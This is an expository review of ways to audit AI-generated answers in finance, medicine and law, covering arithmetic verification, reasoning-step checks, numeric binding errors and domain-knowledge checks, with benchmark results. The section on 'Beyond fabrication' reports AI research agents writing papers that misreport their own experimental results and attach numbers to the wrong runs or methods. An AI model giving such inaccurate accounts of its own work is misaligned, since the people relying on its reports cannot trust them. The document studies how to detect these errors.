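- *x*₁ = 34,550
- *x*₂ = 27,601
- *e* = *x*₁ + *x*₂
- |*e* − *v*| ≤ 0.5

The check accepts an answer of 62,151 and rejects 57,467, the previous year's total. It uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution and lists the statements that conflict. For a single sum, subtraction would give the same result, and Guan and colleagues used plain recalculation on the same questions.

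Across six answering models and three sets of questions, VeriFin accepted no answer that Hall and colleagues knew to be wrong, but it also rejected correct answers. The table shows its results on 600 questions about totals in company filings.

| Model that answered | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 50 | 460 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 | 46 | 92 | 7 |
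| GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 3 | 0 |

How reliable a rejection is depends on the model that wrote the answer. For Llama, 90% of the rejected answers were wrong. GPT-5.5 made only three mistakes, so 37 of its 40 rejected answers were correct. Some of these wrong rejections came from the step before the arithmetic. In one case, VeriFin compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with figures for fiscal 2026.

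These 600 questions are close to a best case for VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built them from the same declared sums that it uses for checking. On 67 questions from FinanceBench, a more varied set, VeriFin returned no verdict on 20 of GPT-5.5's answers, even though 19 of the 59 definitions in its registry were written for that set. This would frustrate a reader who needs an answer to every question, but abstaining is better than approving a number based on a guessed formula.

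### Writing sentences as function calls

Programs can also record how a model put together a sentence that contains no calculation. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GENERATIONPROGRAMS*, have a language model plan each sentence of an answer as a set of function calls on numbered source sentences. The functions are paraphrase, compression (shortening a sentence), fusion (merging several sentences) and extraction (copying one). A plan might look like this:

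```python
fusion(paraphrase(S2), S101)
```

The system then runs the plan, using a language model for each function, and the finished sentence automatically cites sentences 2 and 101. Every sentence therefore has a citation. When GPT-4o simply wrote its answers with citations, 25.8% of its sentences had no citation on ASQA, a set of factual questions, and 40.0% had no citation on LFQA, a set with long answers. Citation F1 rose from 62.7 to 87.1 on ASQA and from 55.4 to 94.4 on LFQA.

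The answers themselves got somewhat worse. The share of expected short answers found in the text fell from 44.0% to 41.0% on ASQA, and word overlap with the reference answers fell from 39.4 to 32.3 on LFQA. Wan and colleagues report a smaller drop when people or stronger language models judged correctness.

A function call of this kind is less certain than arithmetic, because a language model asked to paraphrase a sentence may change its meaning. When checked with an entailment model, 14.2% of function outputs on ASQA and 4.5% on LFQA did not follow from their inputs. Fusion is an obvious risk, because it could combine a sentence about rising revenue with one about rising prices into a claim that one caused the other.

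The record is still useful because a checker can compare each output with the one or two sentences that went into it instead of searching whole documents. But the record covers only rewording and combining text. Wan and colleagues exclude complex reasoning and multi-step inferences from the scope of their method.

### Three questions about an inference

To check an inference made in words, an auditor can ask whether its premises are grounded in the sources, whether the conclusion follows from those premises, and whether the step helps answer the question. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) labels each step of a model's reasoning in much this way. Lee and Hockenmaier call the three properties groundedness, validity and utility in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025).

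Suppose a company's revenue grew by 25% while its prices rose by 5%, and a user asks what caused most of the growth. If the mix of products stayed the same, sales volume grew by about 19% (1.25 / 1.05 = 1.19), so volume was the main cause. An answer could go wrong in three ways.

| Fault | Step in the answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded premise | Prices rose by 20%, so most of the growth came from prices | The report gives 5%, although the conclusion would follow from 20% |
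| Invalid step | Prices rose by 5%, so most of the growth came from prices | The premise is right, but it points to volume |
| Unhelpful step | Prices rose by 5%, so customers paid more for the same goods | This is true and follows, but it doesn't explain the growth |

The annotators for *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* separate the first two faults by assuming that the outside facts are right when they judge the logic, and vice versa. The first step in the table then fails only on its premise, and the second only on its logic. Helpfulness is harder to judge from a single step, and some researchers estimate it from how much a step raises a model's chance of reaching the correct answer.

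Lee and Hockenmaier add a fourth property, coherence, which a step lacks if it depends on something the answer hasn't yet introduced. If a calculation adds 42 and nothing earlier explains the 42, the result may be correct, but a reader can't check it. An auditor would ask for the missing step before judging the rest.

A correct conclusion is weak evidence that the steps before it are sound. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a finding that 51.8% of correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, had invalid reasoning behind them. A model can also reach a correct answer without all the evidence needed to support it. In *FinRCA-Bench*, Ghawate (2026) had a model diagnose why synthetic payment records failed to match. The model gave 254 correct diagnoses in cases where the search had not found all the records needed to establish them. Ghawate traced 95 wrong diagnoses to missing records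 and only 15 to faulty reasoning from sufficient records.

An auditor also needs a rule for steps that build on an earlier mistake. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematical solutions, marks every such step as wrong, since a competition solution has to be correct throughout. An audit is more helpful if it marks the first faulty step and lists the later ones as dependent on it. Otherwise one misread figure can make a page of sound reasoning look wrong, and the person correcting the answer won't know where to begin.

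### How well step checkers work

Automatic step checkers are usually language models. Some are LLM judges, and others are process reward models, which learn to score each step from solutions that people or programs have labelled step by step. In *SAFE* (2026), a checker reads each step as the model writes it and sends faulty steps back with a diagnosis before the model continues.

A model that handles one of the three questions well may not handle another well. In results that Lee and Hockenmaier review, an entailment model did well at checking whether steps were grounded in the sources, but scored more than 10 points below LLM judges at checking whether steps followed from earlier ones. An entailment model that an auditor already uses to check citations may therefore be less suitable for checking reasoning.

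LLM judges catch some kinds of error much better than others. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted eight types of error in records of clinical agents' work and scored judges on how well they distinguished faulty records from sound ones, where 0 means that they couldn't. Judges with access to the full record scored between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patient identifiers, doses, units and codes, but between 0.45 and 0.74 for missing steps and misused clinical evidence. Some judges also appeared to notice an error without treating it as a reason to flag the record.

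Checkers can also be too strict, particularly with unfamiliar methods. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), models that checked standard solutions to linear equations well often failed on valid solutions that used an unusual method. They had particular trouble finding the first invalid step. Majority voting over several attempts sometimes made the results worse, because the attempts shared the same mistake. The same problems are likely when models check a valuation or a legal argument, where there are many more acceptable approaches than for linear equations.

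The same judge can be too lenient on one task and too strict on another. Guan and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 with a simple prompt to judge financial answers from several sources. When given 357 answers from agents and the full record of each agent's work, it accepted 120 of the 190 wrong answers and rejected only 12 of the 167 correct ones. On FinQA questions, it rejected 333 correct answers, and only 37.7% of its verdicts were right.

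The judge also rejected hundreds of correct answers on two other sets where the answer had to be calculated. Guan and colleagues don't analyse its errors, but it may have looked for the number in the text and failed to find it. If so, rerunning the calculation would help with the cases this judge gets wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks like this wherever a step allows them, rather than asking whether the step looks plausible.

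### When a sound step is not an entailment

Suppose a 60-year-old has crushing chest pain, sweating and pain down the left arm, and a model concludes that the doctor should first rule out a heart attack. The conclusion is sound, but the symptoms don't entail it, because other conditions can cause all three. A checker that required strict entailment would reject the step. A checker that only looked for contradictions would be too lenient, since it would also accept "the patient has certainly had a heart attack".

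Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, suggest a standard between these two. Clinical reasoning often involves weighing probabilities or finding the best explanation, so they ask whether each inference is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point. Raters score answers from 1 to 5. An answer with a contradiction or error that could lead to harmful treatment gets 1. A score of 5 requires well-supported inferences with explicit links to the evidence and, where several diagnoses compete, an explanation of why the evidence favours some over others.

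Jiang and colleagues first published the proposed rubric in September 2026 and haven't yet tested whether different raters give the same scores or whether the scores are useful in practice. Clinicians must also decide which findings and alternatives matter in each case. The scores apply to the model's written reasoning, which may not be how it reached its conclusion.

Whether a step is "clinically defensible" is more open to disagreement than whether its premises "entail" its conclusion. An auditor can reduce this disagreement by asking for the rule behind the step, for example that a patient with these symptoms needs tests for a heart attack before a doctor considers less urgent causes. A clinician can then compare the rule with a guideline and decide whether it applies to this patient.

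### Grading a whole derivation

The methods described so far check one step at a time. *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) grades everything an agent does between receiving a financial question and answering it. Experts, mostly current and former investment bankers and private equity investors, wrote 928 questions with reference answers. Each question's rubric has, on average, about 17 yes-or-no criteria and 39 points.

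One question concerns recurring revenue at the business division of Udemy, an online education company. The agent has to find the current figure, $527.2 million, and the rate at which large customers maintain their spending, 97%. It must then assume that this rate applies to all existing customers and that new customers bring in $25 million. Next year's revenue, in millions of dollars, is then 527.2 × 0.97 + 25 = 536.4, a rise of 1.74%.

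The rubric gives 2 points for setting up the multiplication and 5 for its result, so it checks both the program and the value. The final answer is worth 10 of the 30 points listed. An agent that used the wrong rate but did everything else correctly would lose 24 of the 30, because each later value would also be wrong. The rubric is therefore better at showing where a derivation first failed than at measuring how much of the reasoning was sound.

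Ten agents attempted the questions with web search, access to company filings and a Python environment. Two LLM judges graded their work.

- The best agent earned 58.8% of the rubric points, and no agent gave more than 45% of the final answers correctly.
- Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished within 0.3 points of each other on the rubric.
- Rubric scores were on average 16 points higher than final-answer accuracy, so many wrong answers contained a good deal of correct work.
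- The two measures sometimes disagreed about which model was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 8.7 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash on final answers but 2.3 points behind on the rubric.

The agents scored lowest on calculation, but those scores were a misleading measure of their arithmetic. When Wang and colleagues looked only at attempts with full marks for finding the figures and choosing the definitions, most models had similar calculation scores. Models still differed by about 5 points, while scores on easier and harder questions differed by about 50. Most of the difference between models therefore arose before the arithmetic, as one would expect if a single wrong input can lose an agent most of its calculation points. The division into stages is rough, because a program assigned each criterion to a stage by its opening verb.

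The low scores don't measure how often agents fail at ordinary financial work, because a question qualified only if Rogo's own agent and at least one other leading system had answered it incorrectly. Rogo develops AI for finance, and most of the researchers worked there. The two judges agreed almost perfectly on which final answers were correct, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.95 for every model, but they had the reference answer and an expert's rubric, which an auditor checking a new answer doesn't have.

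### Where automatic checking stops

A computer can confirm that a program returns the stated number, but not, from the program alone, that the program does the right calculation. Guan and colleagues describe an agent that was asked how important one business segment, Resource Industries, is to the machinery maker Caterpillar. The agent divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. According to the reference answer, it should have divided by the combined revenue of the company's reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. The agent had found both denominators, and its arithmetic was correct.

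Wrong definitions, methods and interpretations seem to be much more common than slips in arithmetic, at least among agents with tools. Guan and colleagues had a language model sort 190 wrong agent answers by their earliest cause. It attributed 32 to a wrong definition, method or interpretation and only 2 to arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. Most of the rest, 145, had missing or wrong evidence. No person checked the labels, and an early error could hide a later one, but the gap between 32 and 2 would remain even if a fair number of labels were wrong. *QuantEval* (2026) found more trouble with arithmetic. On its reasoning questions, models often identified the relevant formulas but then made errors in calculation or units.

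Rerunning a program also can't reveal an input that the program leaves out. Yin (2026) explains in *Grading the Graders* that substituting a proposed solution into an equation shows that it works, but not that there are no others. For *x*² = 4, the check confirms 2 but doesn't reveal −2. Similarly, a program that adds A's two borrowings can't show that a footnote contains a third.

Software can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, but someone still has to make sure that the statement it proves is the one the question asked about. Yin points out that this is harder when a language model writes both the reasoning and the statement to check.

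Every calculation in the answer about companies A and B passes, but the two ratios treat debt differently. One adds long-term and short-term borrowings, while the other starts from total liabilities. A computer could flag this difference by comparing the programs for the two ratios, as FinQA compares a model's program with a reference, but someone still has to decide which meaning of debt the user intended.

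## Checking what a number refers to

At the end of 2022, the investment group Point72 held 2,854,645 shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra answered 256 when asked how many shares the group held. The model copied that number correctly from a genuine filing, but it is the holding of only one firm in the group. An auditor who followed the citation would find 256 in the filing and would have no calculation to rerun.

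The error is in the number's binding, meaning the entity, concept, period, unit and scope it refers to. Zhu and colleagues call this kind of error "right number, wrong account". Comparing the answer with a known correct one would show that 256 is wrong but not why.

### The five parts of a binding

The entity is the company or person a number belongs to, and the concept is the quantity it measures. The scope is whether the number covers a part or the whole, such as one company or its group. The table shows errors the three models in the study made.

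| Part | What the model reported | What the number was |
|---|---|---|
| Entity and scope | The Point72 group held 256 shares | One firm's holding |
| Concept | ExxonMobil had $4,892 million of debt due within one year | Only its long-term debt due within one year; bank loans bring the total to $4,955 million |
| Period | Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt was $7,832 million at the end of fiscal 2026 | The first-quarter figure; the year-end figure was $9,227 million |
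| Unit | $0.54 million of deferred pay at JPMorgan | $542, from a column in whole dollars |

A reader could catch the Microsoft error from the filing date, but the Point72 error is harder to see. Large investment managers list their US shareholdings every quarter on Form 13F, and firms in one group can file separately. The form's instructions define which firms count towards the group's total. The correct total here covers three filers, and someone who didn't know the rule would have no reason to look for the other two.

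### Separate verdicts on value, binding and support

NumTrace has 540 questions that models answer from a fixed collection of 2,163 documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the questions, 220 are about Form 13F, 200 about deferred executive pay, and 120 about ordinary financial statements. After a model writes its report, a program finds the numbers in it and gives three verdicts on each one it can score.

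- Value passes if the digits match the cited source. For a calculated number, the inputs must match their sources and the arithmetic must be right. This check ignores factors of 1,000, so $0.54 million passes for $542.
- Binding passes if the number in the source refers to what the report claims it does.
- Support passes if the source is an authoritative filing that no later version has replaced, and it backs both the number and its binding.

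The 256 shares pass on value and fail on binding and support.

The main measure is the share of scored numbers that pass on value but fail on binding:

(1/*N*) × Σ *V*ᵢ(1 − *B*ᵢ)

*N* is how many numbers the program scored. *V*ᵢ is 1 if number *i* passes on value and 0 if it fails, and *B*ᵢ is defined the same way for binding. The product is 1 only when a number passes on value but fails on binding. Claude Opus 5.5 had 90 such numbers out of 1,454, or 6.2%.

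The pass rates for value and binding alone don't determine the share of numbers that pass the value check but fail the binding check. Suppose 90 of 100 numbers pass each check. If the same ten numbers fail both, the share is zero, and a value check would have caught every binding error. If no number fails both, the share is 10%, and a value check would have caught none of the binding errors.

The models in the study were much closer to the second case. The published figures imply that all 90 of Claude's binding failures and all 71 of GPT-6 Astra's passed the value check, so comparing digits with the source would not have caught any of them.

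### Group holdings

Zhu and colleagues ran the three models in October 2026. Each model searched the collection through the same fixed series of steps and answered every question once.

| Share of scored numbers that pass | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, all questions | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Binding, all questions | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Binding, financial statements | 98.2% | 99.3% | 92.5% |
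| Binding, deferred pay | 99.0% | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| Binding, Form 13F | 81.8% | 82.7% | 65.4% |
| Binding, group holdings only | 48.5% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

Most of the errors are on Form 13F, especially in questions about a group's combined holding. On these questions, about 91% of the numbers passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check. On questions about a single firm's position on the same form, 88% to 100% passed the binding check. The models can therefore read the form, but they often fail to combine the positions of the firms in a group. In half of the binding errors on group questions (86 of 172), the number matched a single firm's position exactly. For example, Claude reported Jennison Associates' 23,240,649 Broadcom shares as the holding of the whole Prudential group, which held 28,526,203.

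Even the passing answers may not show much understanding of groups. In 24 of the 60 group questions, no other firm's shares counted that quarter, so the group's total equaled the main filer's own holding. A model that ignored groups would have been right on 40% of the questions, close to the pass rates in the table.

The group results also come from only nine groups, which gives a plausible range of 29% to 68% for Claude, 22% to 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 29% to 59% for DeepSeek. Some of the failures may be due to search, since each model received at most 30 passages per question. In a separate test with standard queries, a search of that size found everything needed for only 57% of the questions. Without the other firms' filings, a model could not have given the right total, though its answer could still have included a warning that the total might be incomplete.

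### What counts as a binding error

Zhu and colleagues use the phrase "right number, wrong account" both for copied numbers with the wrong label and for correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. For one question, DeepSeek had to work out how the values of Jefferies Financial Group's three largest positions had changed over a quarter. It correctly subtracted one value of the company's Alphabet shares from another, but it left out the largest position, an S&P 500 fund.

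In 179 of the 394 binding errors that passed on value, the only recorded fault was that a correct calculation gave a different result from the reference answer. These are real mistakes, but many could equally count as reasoning errors. Leaving them out lowers this category's share of failing numbers from 82% to 72% for Claude and from 68% to 54% for DeepSeek. It is still the largest category for all three models.

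In another 37 of the errors, the model gave the same number as the reference answer. One question was about Apple's deferred-pay rules in fiscal 2022, but the model cited the fiscal 2024 statement. The limit was 50% in both years, so the answer was right only because Apple hadn't changed its rule. Comparing the answer with the reference would not reveal this error, and the same mistake would produce a wrong answer for a company that had changed its limit.

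### How far to trust the scorer

When the researchers examined 224 of Claude's apparent failures, they found that 172 were errors in the first version of the scoring program, such as misreading a date written in words or treating a refusal as a missing answer. Fixing these errors raised Claude's binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to its answers. The original figure had overstated Claude's binding failures nearly fivefold.

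A financial analyst then checked 360 numbers by hand. The analyst's binding pass rate, weighted to represent all the scored numbers, was 88.0%, compared with 90.6% for the repaired program. The errors are unevenly spread. The analyst passed 94.4% of Claude's numbers and 89.7% of GPT-6 Astra's, whereas the program had scored GPT-6 Astra slightly higher. The margins of error overlap, so neither ranking is reliable. On group holdings, the analyst rejected 11 of the 14 sampled numbers that the program had passed, so the true rates there are probably even lower than the table shows.

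The reference answers depend on 216 written rules. Only 22 follow an outside authority, such as the instructions for Form 13F. The other 194 are the researchers' own choices, and other reasonable choices would change some of the answers. For example, the reference includes debt due within a year for 9 of the 12 questions about long-term debt, although the standard XBRL definition does not specify this. An independent programmer who worked only from the written rules got the same result for 443 of 444 sampled answers, which shows that the rules are clear but not that they are the right ones.

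The program also gave no verdict on 36.8% of Claude's numbers, compared with 4.3% of GPT-6 Astra's, mostly because it couldn't match the cited source to a fact in its records. Claude's 93.8% is therefore based on less than two thirds of the numbers Claude wrote.

### Misplaced numbers in papers written by AI agents

The same kind of error appears outside finance. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied research papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. In an earlier benchmark, nine agents had each written follow-ups to fifteen published papers, and an LLM judge had passed only 21 of the 135 results as honest accounts of the work. People often call such failures fabrication. The researchers took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for each one in the output files from the agent's experiments.

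Excluding 45 items that weren't results, 158 of the numbers were traceable and 53 were unsupported. Of the unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but only as the result of a different experiment, measure or run. That is 81% when weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another gave its new method a score of 0.9992, which belonged to the method it was supposed to improve on.

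Checking whether a reported number appears anywhere in the files catches few such errors. This check accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of the study's two samples and 95% in the other.

That result also weakens the case that the agents rarely invent numbers. The researchers made false values by adding seven to the last decimal place of real ones, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590, and 88% of these still matched something in the files. If all 53 unsupported numbers had been invented and had the same chance of a match, about 47 would have matched, which is how many did. The false values may match unusually often because they are so close to real results, and most of the published examples look like mix-ups. But at least one looks like a coincidence. The paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

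An auditor can act on the finding without determining what caused the errors, because in either case the auditor needs to check which run produced the number.

### "Not verified" does not mean false

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker to answer that question. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to each matching entry in the files. It also tests ten slightly altered versions of the number, and certifies the original only if its best match scores high enough and scores higher than the best match for every altered version.

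One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the checker certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify the result.

The checker is usually right when it certifies a number. Annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But on the papers that the researchers kept back for testing, it certified only 23% of the numbers, and 57% of the rest were also traceable. Out of 100 numbers, it would leave 77 uncertified, and about 44 of those would be traceable. Someone who treated "not verified" as "false" would therefore reject more traceable numbers than untraceable ones.

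The checker can miss a sound number when a sentence contains several results, which weakens the match between words and labels, or when a similar entry in a log file scores higher. Clear labels make certification easier, which complicates comparisons between agents. The checker certified 76% of the numbers from one OpenAI agent but only 8% to 17% from each of the seven agents from other developers.

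The researchers attribute this gap to differences in how traceable the numbers are, because in their labelled samples the checker found about half of the traceable numbers whichever agent had written them. However, about 40% of each paper's sample came from numbers the checker had already certified, which makes those rates more similar. The OpenAI agents may have better numbers, or they may just give their files more helpful names.

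A language model makes the opposite mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. Among the numbers not used to tune either method, annotators could trace 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted. An auditor could reasonably pass numbers that both methods accept and send the rest to a person.

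### Right answers with the wrong citation

The Point72 answer attaches a correctly copied number to the wrong claim. An answer can also be right while its citation points to something else. In *Same-Number Citation Swaps*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini, now an old model, write 192 calculations and cite a table cell or passage for each input. The model got the right number in 170 of them, but 27 of those cited places that didn't supply the figures the question required.

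These 27 were easy to catch because the quoted words or numbers didn't match the cited location. The researchers then removed that clue by moving citations to a different cell containing the same number. In one test, the question was about 2010 but the new citation pointed to 2011, and both cells contained $191. The verifier, a model called Jev that estimates the probability that a citation supports a claim, still accepted four of six of these wrong citations. It also rejected two of six harmless swaps, such as citing one year's opening balance instead of the previous year's identical closing balance.

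Repeating the column heading next to the citation helped Jev reject some wrong years but also made it less likely to accept some valid alternatives. The tests are small, but they show why an auditor should compare the meaning of the two cells rather than accept any matching number, which is too lenient, or only the original cell, which is too strict.

### Whether binding is a fourth property

A separate binding check finds errors that other checks miss, but binding is arguably part of evidence rather than a fourth property alongside evidence, reasoning and knowledge. A passage supports a clause only when read in context, and in context the 256 refers to one firm. NumTrace's support verdict reflects this, since any number that fails on binding also fails on support.

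VeriFin also handles binding as part of finding the evidence, since it accepts an input only if the concept, period and unit fit the question. But Hall and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong concepts get past this step and show up later as a failed equation. This could happen if the system retrieved a company's total profit where the formula needs its net income. A reader could work out the cause from the conflicting figures, but the verdict would look like a calculation error.

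Reading a number in context isn't always enough. Filers reported the value of holdings on Form 13F in thousands of dollars before 3 January 2023, and have reported it in dollars since then. Someone who reads "5,000" in a row without a unit needs to know that rule and the filing date to tell whether it means $5,000 or $5 million. In such cases, the evidence includes the number and its label, but interpreting the label takes domain knowledge.

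For medicine, *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a clinical trial result by its comparison, population, outcome, time point and conditions of analysis. The list differs from the one for finance because death rates after 30 and 90 days are different results, even within the same trial.

*EviStreams* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed mistakes that current models made when extracting data from trials. Of roughly 300 genuine errors, 160 involved the wrong treatment group, time point, set of patients, denominator or regimen. Most of the others were omissions. Omissions had been by far the most common fault in outcome data when *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024. However, 68% of all the discrepancies *EviStreams* reviewed came from the reference data,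 the review's conventions or the scoring rather than the model. As with NumTrace's 194 rules, people first have to agree on what the number should refer to.

An error's category also depends on who classifies it. Guan and colleagues have no category for binding errors. They use separate categories for wrong periods, mismatched companies or units, and wrong definitions. The first two categories account for only 11 of their 190 errors, while Zhu and colleagues count between 68% and 82% of failing numbers as binding errors. The two studies use different tasks, but they also draw the boundaries between categories differently. In one of the 190 wrong answers, the agent took figures from a table of total pre-tax income when the question required income from continuing operations. It reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. This could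 count as a wrong source, a wrong definition or a binding error.

It therefore seems better to treat binding as the point where evidence and domain knowledge meet than as a fourth kind of attribution. Binding is part of what a clause means, whereas the three attributions are information attached to the clause and have to agree with its binding. Binding should still get its own verdict, because a single pass or fail would hide that the digits were right but the meaning was wrong. A checker can do this by writing the five parts next to each number twice, once as the answer uses the number and once as the source gives it.

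When an answer compares two numbers, the auditor also has to compare their records. In another wrong answer that Guan and colleagues describe, the agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. That comparison is unsound even if each number is correctly labelled.

The answer about companies A and B has the same fault. Every balance-sheet figure belongs to the right company and line, but the concepts recorded for the two companies' ratios would differ.

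## Checking the domain knowledge an answer relies on

Financial, clinical and legal documents are written for readers who know the field. A balance sheet lists borrowings without defining debt, and a medical record gives a blood pressure without the threshold for hypertension. Domain knowledge here means the definitions, rules, standards and professional conventions that the cited documents rely on but don't state. FINLFQA's concept recall tests only whether a model names the right concept. An auditor also has to check whether the rule the model uses under that name is correct and applies to the case.

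### Four steps for checking an assumption

The auditor first writes the assumption as a full sentence. The auditor can find it by trying another reasonable definition and seeing whether the clause changes. For example, Company A's debt-to-equity ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.9 if debt includes unpaid bills, so the answer must rely on the assumption that debt means borrowings only.

The second step is to find an authority, such as a statute, a current clinical guideline or the accounting standard the company follows. Searching with a neutral question, such as "Which liabilities count as debt in this ratio?", can turn up competing definitions, while searching for the answer's own wording tends to find pages that support it. The right authority depends on why the user is asking. If a loan agreement limits the ratio, the agreement's definition matters more than a textbook's.

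Third, the auditor compares the assumption with the authority's text, including any conditions and exceptions. Fourth, the auditor checks whether the rule applies to this case, on this date and in this jurisdiction. Both definitions of debt in the answer about companies A and B pass the third step, but the comparison between the companies fails the fourth.

Many accounting rules are correct under one set of standards and wrong under another. US rules let a company value its inventory as if it sold its newest stock first, a method known as LIFO, while international standards forbid this. An answer might misstate the US rule as forbidding LIFO, or it might state the rule correctly but misapply it to the accounts of a company that reports under international standards. Looking up the US rule would catch only the first mistake.

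*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??* (2025) describes two wrong answers from small medical models, one with a factual error and the other with a reasoning error. The first attributed the effect of carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, to free radicals, when the drug works by cross-linking DNA. The second made only correct statements about treatments for an eye condition but chose fluorometholone, a steroid, without comparing it with ketotifen, which has fewer side effects and was the better choice.

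Under what Chinese law calls apparent agency, a company can be bound by a contract that an employee had no authority to sign if the other party reasonably and in good faith believed the employee had it. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of errors by legal AI agents, uses this rule to illustrate both kinds of mistake. A model misstates the rule if it adds a requirement that someone be at fault. It misapplies the rule if it lists the requirements correctly but finds good faith in a party who, according to the question, knew the employee had no authority.

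Most of the agents that Zhou and colleagues tested had a separate tool for each check. One tool returned the full text of a legal article when given its number, and another judged whether an article applied to a set of facts. The lookup is reliable if the database is complete and current. Auditors should expect more errors from the other tool because it requires legal judgement.

### Knowledge Index and information gain

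*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??*, first published in June 2025, proposes scoring the facts in a model's reasoning separately from the progress each step makes towards the answer.

For the first score, GPT-4o splits the reasoning into steps, picks out the medical fact in each one and turns it into a question. It then retrieves an answer from medical textbooks and judges whether the step is consistent with it. The Knowledge Index (KI) is the share of consistent steps:

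KI = (1/*t*) Σ *c*ᵢ

Here *t* is the number of steps, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if step *i* is consistent with the textbook and 0 if it isn't.

The second score, information gain, measures how much the steps help another model predict the correct answer. After each step, that model reads the question and the reasoning so far, and a program records the probability *P*ᵢ it gives to the correct answer. The program converts this to perplexity, a measure of how surprising the answer is. For an answer of *N* tokens (the units of text a model processes), the standard formula is PPLᵢ = *P*ᵢ^(−1/*N*). If the answer is a single token, perplexity is simply 1/*P*ᵢ, so a probability of 20% gives a perplexity of 5. Information gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

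Δ*I* = (1/*t*) Σ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ)

Suppose a drug damaged a patient's hearing, and a multiple-choice question asks how the drug works. The correct option is that it cross-links DNA. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Consistent with textbook | Probability of correct option | Perplexity | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | | 20% | 5 | |
| 1. Some chemotherapy drugs damage hearing | Yes | 25% | 4 | 1 |
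| 2. Cisplatin is one of them | Yes | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 3. It is the only one, and it cross-links DNA | No | 80% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 4. Cisplatin contains platinum | Yes | 62.5% | 1.6 | −0.35 |

KI is 3/4, or 0.75, and information gain is (1 + 2 + 0.75 − 0.35) / 4 = 0.85. The third step is partly false, because carboplatin can also damage hearing, but it brings the model closer to the answer. The fourth step is true but doesn't help, and a single score would hide this difference between the two steps.

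The average ignores every perplexity between the first and the last, because these cancel out when the falls are added up, leaving Δ*I* = (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) / *t*. In the example, this is (5 − 1.6) / 4 = 0.85. Splitting the same reasoning into eight steps would halve the score to 0.425. Perplexity also gives more weight to early progress, so raising the probability from 20% to 25% counts for more than raising it from 50% to 80%. The individual falls are more informative than their average, since they at least show where the reasoning went off course.

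For an audit, KI is the more practical score because it doesn't require the correct answer. But it measures only whether facts are correct, not whether they apply. The answer that chose fluorometholone got every medical fact right, so it could have a perfect KI even though the treatment was wrong.

### What the two scores showed on small models

The researchers trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on medical questions. One was the ordinary base model, and the other, Qwen-R1, had already learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, mostly about mathematics and code. The researchers put each through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate worked answers. They then also tested each one after reinforcement learning (RL), which here rewarded correct final answers. The table gives averages over five medical benchmarks.

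| Model and training | Accuracy | Information gain | KI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-R1, SFT | 38.07% | 2.249 | 56.49% |
| Qwen-R1, SFT and RL | 31.48% | 2.309 | 54.29% |
| Base, SFT | 52.79% | 2.347 | 63.40% |
| Base, SFT and RL | 60.02% | 2.348 | 64.23% |

The base model did better on every measure, so earlier training in mathematical reasoning didn't make up for weaker medical knowledge. The paper's text doesn't match its table in two places. The text gives the base model's final accuracy as 54.06%, but the five benchmark scores average 60.02%. It also describes a minor improvement in Qwen-R1's general performance after reinforcement learning, but accuracy fell by 6.6 points and KI by 2.2, and only information gain rose.

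The paper reports a correlation of 0.998 between KI and accuracy but doesn't state how many data points this covers. The number is almost certainly four, one for each row of the table. The four rows give exactly 0.998 when the mistaken accuracy of 54.06% is used instead of the correct 60.02%. They then also give a correlation of about 0.70 for information gain, which matches the paper's statement that this correlation was 0.3 lower. With the correct accuracy, the correlation with KI is 0.987.

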